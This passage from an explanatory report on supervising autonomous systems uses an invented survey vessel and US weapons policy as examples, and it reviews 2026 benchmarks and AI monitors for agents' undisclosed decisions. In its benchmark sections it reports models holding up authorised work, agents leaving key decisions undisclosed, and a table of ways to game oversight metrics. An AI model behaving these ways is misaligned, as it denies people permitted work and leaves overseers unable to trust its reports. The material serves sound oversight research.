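If the system prompts an operator who never answers, an old instruction may stay in force. A time-limited pre-authorisation instead expires unless the operator renews it. For example, the operator could allow the vessel to enter channels at least 10 km wide until midnight on day 15. If nobody renews the permission, the vessel stays out of channels after that.

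| Method | Who has to notice the change | What happens if the operator says nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts at fixed intervals | The operator | The system takes its default action | Most prompts find nothing new, so attention declines |
| Prompts on divergence | The system | The system takes its default action | The system sends no prompt if it misses the change |
| Permissions that expire | Nobody | The system loses the permission | A permission can run out when the system still needs it |

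A planner can use the rate of divergence to choose when a permission ends. If divergences occur every ten days on average, the chance that a permission is outdated reaches 10% after about 25 hours, so an operator who will accept no more than that should let it last about a day. The permission could also end when a condition is met, such as the ice edge moving more than 32 km from its forecast position.

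The deadline on a permission should apply to starting the action, and permission to start should include whatever the vessel needs to finish safely. A vessel that enters a channel at 23:00 with a permission that ends at midnight should still be allowed to leave by the safest route after midnight. Expiry adds work but little protection if operators renew permissions as automatically as they approve prompts.

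Governments also have to re-confirm some of their own decisions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy. Agency heads may make exceptions of up to a year and must report each one in writing within 30 days. After a year, an exception lapses unless someone makes the case for it again.

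A US military memo of September 2026 on counter-drone systems sets out a different response to silence. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials will issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests show that the risk is low or manageable. If an official does not answer a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the office of the Secretary of War. An unanswered request therefore goes to someone more senior instead of being treated as approved or refused. A long mission could have a similar arrangement, with a second person on shore who has the authority to answer when the operator doesn't. That person would need to know the operator's priorities and have enough time left to act on them.

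### The rule in Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires tests that give enough confidence that a weapon will complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do this, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

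Suppose a commander sends a weapon to attack a radar inside a certain area within one hour. If the hour runs out before the attack is complete, the weapon can ask the operator whether to continue, but if the link is down, it must end the engagement. The rule does not let a weapon continue by default once it can no longer stay within its limits. When a weapon needs approval from senior officials, they must check before formal development that its design follows the rule.

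The rule works only if the weapon can detect that it has reached a limit and the limits cover the change that matters. If civilians enter the area during the hour, the weapon is still within its time and area limits. It would stop only if another limit dealt with civilians and the weapon could detect them.

Ending an engagement can also be dangerous. A ship's defences might reach a time limit while missiles are still approaching. The directive acknowledges the general problem, stating that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target. Commanders have to set limits wide enough for the weapon to complete its task, but wider limits allow circumstances to change more before the weapon has to request re-confirmation.

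The directive also requires controls that a trained operator can easily understand, for instance by showing which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. They must give feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. These requirements cover the default action and part of "what changed", but they don't explicitly require the controls to show which assumption failed or how long the operator has to answer.

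The approval of the weapons themselves may also need re-confirming. A new version of an approved weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The approval has no fixed end date, so somebody has to notice when the difference has become substantial. The directive's requirement to monitor for changes in a weapon's environment, data and use should help. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

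### The revision ordered in 2026

In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The memorandum calls for the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but does not specify what should happen to the rule on ending an engagement or consulting the operator.

The update was due in early September. It was still not public at the end of that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays reporting by The Washington Post. No report of its release had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version, and any changes remain unknown.

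Officials have described the current rules differently. A Defense Department official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack a target without further human approval. A commander can exercise that judgment earlier, when setting the weapon's limits and activating it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions, which people still understand differently.

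Other recent documents suggest that the military may want fewer consultations. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. An operator's silence would then allow the action, whereas today a person has to start it. Adevărul reports that at talks in Geneva in September, the United States and Russia had a draft international agreement changed to remove the requirement that a person verify targets identified by AI. Neither document determines what the revised directive will contain.

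The Senate's defence bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, though NOTUS notes that it does not specify what that judgement would involve. The bill had not passed as of 17 November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and it will expire unless Congress enacts it before 3 January 2027.

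The annual review is like a re-confirmation prompt at a fixed interval, and a year may be too long. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. The Pentagon could keep the yearly review and hold an earlier one whenever a new capability makes an assumption behind the rules false.

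## Measuring whether the supervision works

A system can stop at every planned decision point and still make many consequential choices alone, so supervisors need two figures. *Compliance* is the share of planned decision points at which the system stopped and consulted the operator. *Coverage* is the share of consequential choices that a person either decided in time or validly pre-authorised. A choice is consequential if enough depends on it that the operator would want a say.

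### Four planned stops and twenty choices

Suppose the survey vessel returns after 30 days, having sent all four of its planned questions on time. Its compliance is 100%. Reviewers then find 20 consequential choices in its log.

| Who made the choice | Number |
|---|---|
| The operator, in time | 12 |
| The vessel, under a valid pre-authorisation | 3 |
| The vessel, with neither | 5 |

coverage = (12 + 3) / 20 = 75%

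Four of the operator's 12 decisions came from the planned questions, and the other eight came from prompts that the vessel sent when something changed. Of the five uncovered choices, two were detours that used fuel reserved for later, one was to skip a stretch of ice edge, one was to enter a channel on an expired permission, and one had closed before the question about it reached the operator.

A pre-authorisation is valid only if it is still in force, its conditions hold, and the operator understood what it allowed. Permission to "take any reasonable route" would cover almost every choice on the voyage, but the operator would have decided very little by giving it.

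Coverage also gives every choice equal weight. If the reviewers instead weight each choice by what was at stake, and the five uncovered choices carry 60% of the total weight, weighted coverage is only 40%.

Compliance is easy to report because it comes straight from the log, but it doesn't show whether the operator affects the system's decisions. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises the habit of describing a system as having a "human in the loop" without showing that effect. High coverage is better evidence, but it counts bad decisions along with good ones. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks. A supervisor therefore also has to measure how well the operator decides.

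### Other measures, and how to game them

Five more measures help to explain why coverage is high or low. A planner could improve any of these figures without improving the supervision.

| Measure | What it records | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Share of planned points at which the system consulted | Plan fewer points |
| Coverage | Share of consequential choices that a person decided or validly pre-authorised | Call fewer choices consequential, or sign very broad permissions |
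| Lead time left | Time between asking the operator and the last useful moment for an answer | Ask days early, before there is evidence to decide on |
| Consultation delay | Time from a divergence to the question about it | Start the clock when the system notices the divergence, not when it happens |
| Obsolete share | Share of planned points that went out of date | Write questions too vague to go out of date |
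| Needless prompts | Prompts whose answer could not have changed anything important | Ask very rarely |
| Planted errors caught | Share of deliberately inserted errors that the operator rejects | Plant obvious errors, or reject nearly everything |

The share of questions that left the operator enough time to answer is a better measure than the average lead time, which can hide failures. If one question leaves 20 hours and another leaves none, the average of 10 hours looks adequate, but the operator had no say in one of the two choices.

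Needless prompts are hard to count from the answers alone, because a supervisor may answer "continue" after careful checking or out of approval fatigue. *LHAW* offers a more objective measure for AI agents, the performance gain per question. Testers run the same tasks with and without a user available, then divide the improvement by the number of questions the agent asked.

Planted errors can be used to estimate *r*, the operator's catch rate in the single-prompt rule. For example, a test question could recommend a route that the attached ice chart shows to be closed. If the operator rejects eight of ten such recommendations, the estimate of *r* is 80%, but with only ten questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. On a live mission, the vessel must not be able to act on the answer to a planted question.

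Gaming is easier to spot when supervisors report measures in pairs. An operator who rejects everything will catch every planted error but will also reject many sound plans. A vessel that rarely prompts its operator will send few needless prompts but will have low coverage.

### Testing a supervision scheme in simulation

One voyage cannot show whether a different scheme would have done better. A simulation can, because the same surprises can happen under each scheme:

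1. Prepare a set of simulated voyages. Before anyone runs them, have at least two independent judges list the consequential choices in each, working separately.
2. Insert divergences of known size and timing. The ice edge might move 10, 30 or 60 km on day 3, 9 or 15. Leave some voyages unchanged, to count needless prompts.
3. Run every voyage under each supervision scheme, such as four fixed dates, dates that the supervisor revises after each forecast, and a prompt every two days.
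4. Use real operators for at least some of the runs, and don't tell them which voyages contain a divergence.
5. Have the judges label the choices again from the finished logs, without knowing which scheme produced each log.

Three sizes and three dates give nine altered voyages. Adding three unaltered ones and running all 12 under three schemes makes 36 runs. An operator who has already seen a voyage will remember its surprise, so no operator should get the same voyage twice.

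*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which deals with software agents, recommends comparing selective consultation with both human-driven and fully automated work, and recording the number of questions and the elapsed time. For the vessel, that would mean testing two more schemes, one in which a person decides everything and one in which the vessel asks nothing. If the vessel does just as well without asking, the operator's answers aren't helping, and the cause might be poor timing, poor questions or poor decisions.

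Gulati and colleagues gave AI agents answers at set times, which suggests a way to separate these causes. In some runs, testers can put the right question to the operator at a set time, whether or not the vessel would have asked. These runs show how much a timely answer helps, and ordinary runs then show how much of that benefit the vessel gets by asking on its own.

Whether a missed divergence counts as a failure depends on its size. The planned routes tolerate an error of 32 km, so a scheme that misses every 10 km shift of the ice edge may still be working well, but one that misses the 60 km shifts is failing.

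### What 60 clean runs can prove

Suppose a scheme gets through 60 independent simulated missions without missing a consultation. If the true chance of a miss is *p* per mission, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

A scheme that misses a consultation in about one mission in 20 could still pass the test. After *n* runs with no missed consultations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*.

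| Independent runs without a miss | Highest miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Few teams can pay people to supervise 3,000 simulated voyages. Simulated operators can cover the remaining runs, as long as the testers check them against real operators.

The runs also have to be independent. Sixty voyages that start from the same ice forecast and use the same operator may all succeed or fail for the same reason, so they count as fewer than 60 independent runs. The 120 contacts within one voyage don't count as 120 runs either.

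The same caution applies to the invented vessel's 75% coverage. Even if its 20 choices were a random sample of the choices that arise on such voyages, long-run coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

### Benchmarks of asking for help

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents ask for help at the right moments. The researchers took 300 programming and database tasks that leading models could mostly solve and planted 1,131 gaps in them. Some gaps were missing facts, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Others were ambiguous or contradictory instructions. Agents could ask a simulated human questions, but it answered only those about the planted gaps.

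The researchers designed the gaps so that an agent could not guess its way past them, and kept a task only if models without access to the human solved it no more than 5% of the time. They scored the questions in two ways:

- *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that were about a planted gap.
- *Recall* is the share of planted gaps that the agent asked about.

Ask-F1 combines the two:

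Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, so an agent can't score well by flooding the user with questions.

The benchmark also shows that a list of questions written at the start is not enough, because most of the gaps became visible only once the work was under way. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the description of a database task, its questions covered 11% of the gaps. When it could also explore the database, they covered 61%.

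In the original tests for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, models solved 75% to 89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. Newer models do much better. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the benchmark's ranking with 79.67% of tasks solved, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33% and Grok 4.7 with 76.00%. Claude Opus 4.6 was at 38.33%, up from 24% when the benchmark came out, so the testing has probably changed too. But the difference between the two Claude models is large even within the same ranking. The share of tasks solved doesn't show how many irrelevant questions a model asked.

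Scores also depend on the software and instructions around the model. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding tools. When OpenAI's Codex was told that it must ask questions and would fail otherwise, its success rate rose from 7% to 53%, and its questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt. Under similar instructions, Anthropic's Claude Code reached only 12%, and its best result with any instructions was 15%. A supervisor should therefore test the model, software and instructions together, as they intend to use them, and test again after changing the instructions.

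Even when an agent asks, it may ask too late. In 100 office-style sessions per model, Gulati and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Even 43% of the way through is late for a question about the goal. The same method would also measure how often and how late newer agents ask.

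Another benchmark, *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), deals with permission rather than missing facts. It contains 156 short scenarios in which a model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios include 48 pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether an agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. Three computer science students labelled the right response to each scenario, and ten models then chose their own responses.

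Pochampally also wrote a crude rule that searched for risky words, to show that a method can score high agreement while ignoring what matters. The rule, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios, agreed with the students on 69.1% of them, a higher rate than eight of the ten models. But it changed its answer in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%). The models' behaviour changed as intended in 46% to 71% of pairs. Testers of the survey vessel could use the same paired design by running a voyage with the eastern channel open and then closed, and checking that the vessel's question changes.

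All ten models also asked less often when they had to do the work themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of cases when judging a proposed action, but ended with a question to the user in only 4.2% when it carried out the same tasks with tools. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, but a model's answers to a questionnaire are evidently a poor predictor of when it will consult the user.

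Supervisors also make the opposite mistake of blocking authorised work. In the 15,900 trials of *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models judged whether an agent should go ahead with an action. Pochampally reports that they held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through.

The three models Pochampally tested did much better with written rules, scoring between 97.3% and 100% when a policy stated exactly when to ask. This is good evidence for naming triggers explicitly, at least for choices the planner has foreseen.

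### Finding decisions that the agent did not mention

A person can't decide something they have never heard about. One remedy is a *monitor*, a second AI that reads the agent's work and points out decisions that the user should check. In October 2026, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, published a test of such monitors for software work. It has three parts, each with 100 examples:

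- In one part, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from the instructions for finished programs. The monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the remaining instructions didn't cover.
- In another, they planted 500 changes in programs, five in each. Every change contradicted the instructions, but the programs still passed their existing tests.
- The last part uses real conversations between programmers and coding agents. Each one stops just before the user objected to something the agent had done, and the monitor has to identify the decision that led to the objection.

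Sun and colleagues also propose helping monitors with an *evidence-grounded behaviour graph*. Ordinary software sorts the record into small units, such as a request, the action the agent took and its result. It then groups related units and links them, keeping a reference to the original text or code. The monitor reads the graph and can check any claim against its source. The method needs no extra training.

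The graph improved most scores for the eight models tested. On the planted changes, for example, GLM-5.3's score for locating the altered code rose from 0.56 to 0.71 out of 1. In the real conversations, the best monitors cited a correct piece of evidence in only 61% of cases. The models ran with their reasoning switched off or set low, so these scores may understate what they can do.

A separate test measured false alarms. For each part, three monitors judged 50 examples that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that did not. The table shows the results for the real conversations. Its last column shows how many alerts would be justified if only one conversation in ten contained such a decision.

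| Monitor | Real decisions flagged | False alarms | Justified alerts at one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with the graph | 94% | 84% | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Kimi K3 with the graph | 58% | 30% | 18% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 12% |
| GLM-5.3 with the graph | 54% | 16% | 27% |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught nearly every decision because it raised an alert nearly every time. GLM-5.3 with the graph missed almost half of the decisions, but if one case in ten contained a real decision, its alerts would be more than twice as likely as Luna's to deserve attention. At that rate, 27% of GLM-5.3's alerts would be justified, compared with about 77% in the test, where half of the examples contained a real decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that testers must reweight such samples to match the cases a system meets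 in use.

Sun and colleagues also added the method to Codex and tested it on five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one, Codex had to choose between versions of a classifier. Without the review, it picked the highest-scoring version, which got 90 out of 120 against 86 for the original. With the review, it found that 8 of the 80 extra training examples came from the data used for scoring, told the user and kept the original. In all five tasks, Codex disclosed the key problem only with the review. These results show that the method can work, but each task ran only once in each condition, which is too few runs to estimate how often it does.

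### Judging importance without hindsight

One objection to measuring coverage is that nobody knows which choices were consequential until the mission is over. A detour that looks trivial on day 10 may turn out to have ended the survey. If reviewers use the outcome to decide which choices counted, they will blame supervisors for things nobody could have known and excuse risky choices that happened to end well.

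Reviewers can instead ask what a choice could have changed, given what was known at the time. *LHAW* does something similar for missing information in AI tasks. It removes a detail from the instructions, runs agents on the task several times, and labels the detail based on the results across all the runs. The detail is outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if the results vary, and benign if the agents reliably succeed without it.

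The same method would work for the detour. The judges start from the vessel's position and forecast on day 10 and simulate 100 voyages in which it takes the detour and 100 in which it waits for the ice to clear. Suppose it has enough fuel for the southern leg in 35 of the detour voyages and 80 of the waiting ones. If the operator said in port that a difference of 10 percentage points matters, the choice was consequential, even if the real vessel got lucky and had fuel to spare.

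Hindsight can still help reviewers find choices they would otherwise overlook. Sun and colleagues used each user's later objection to locate the decision behind it, but accepted the case only if evidence from before the objection showed that the decision mattered. In a second review, independent reviewers agreed on 93 of the 100 conversations.

This is why judges should label the choices both before and after a test. Suppose that after the vessel's voyage they add four uncovered choices to the original 20, and only one of the four was recognisable at the time. Coverage of the recognisable choices is 15/21, or 71%, which is the fair figure for judging the supervisor. Coverage of all the choices is 15/24, or 63%, and the difference shows how much the forecast missed.

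Judges will also disagree about what deserves a person's attention. Pochampally's three students gave the same answer in 79 of the 156 scenarios. Using a different student's answers as the standard changed one model's agreement score by as much as 25 points but barely changed the models' ranking. Coverage is therefore probably more reliable for comparing two schemes under the same judges than for setting a pass mark.

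Judges from the planning team are likely to share its blind spots, so at least one judge should come from outside the team and know the mission area. For the Alaskan survey, that could have been someone from the whaling commission, who would have put the hunting season on the list before the vessels sailed.
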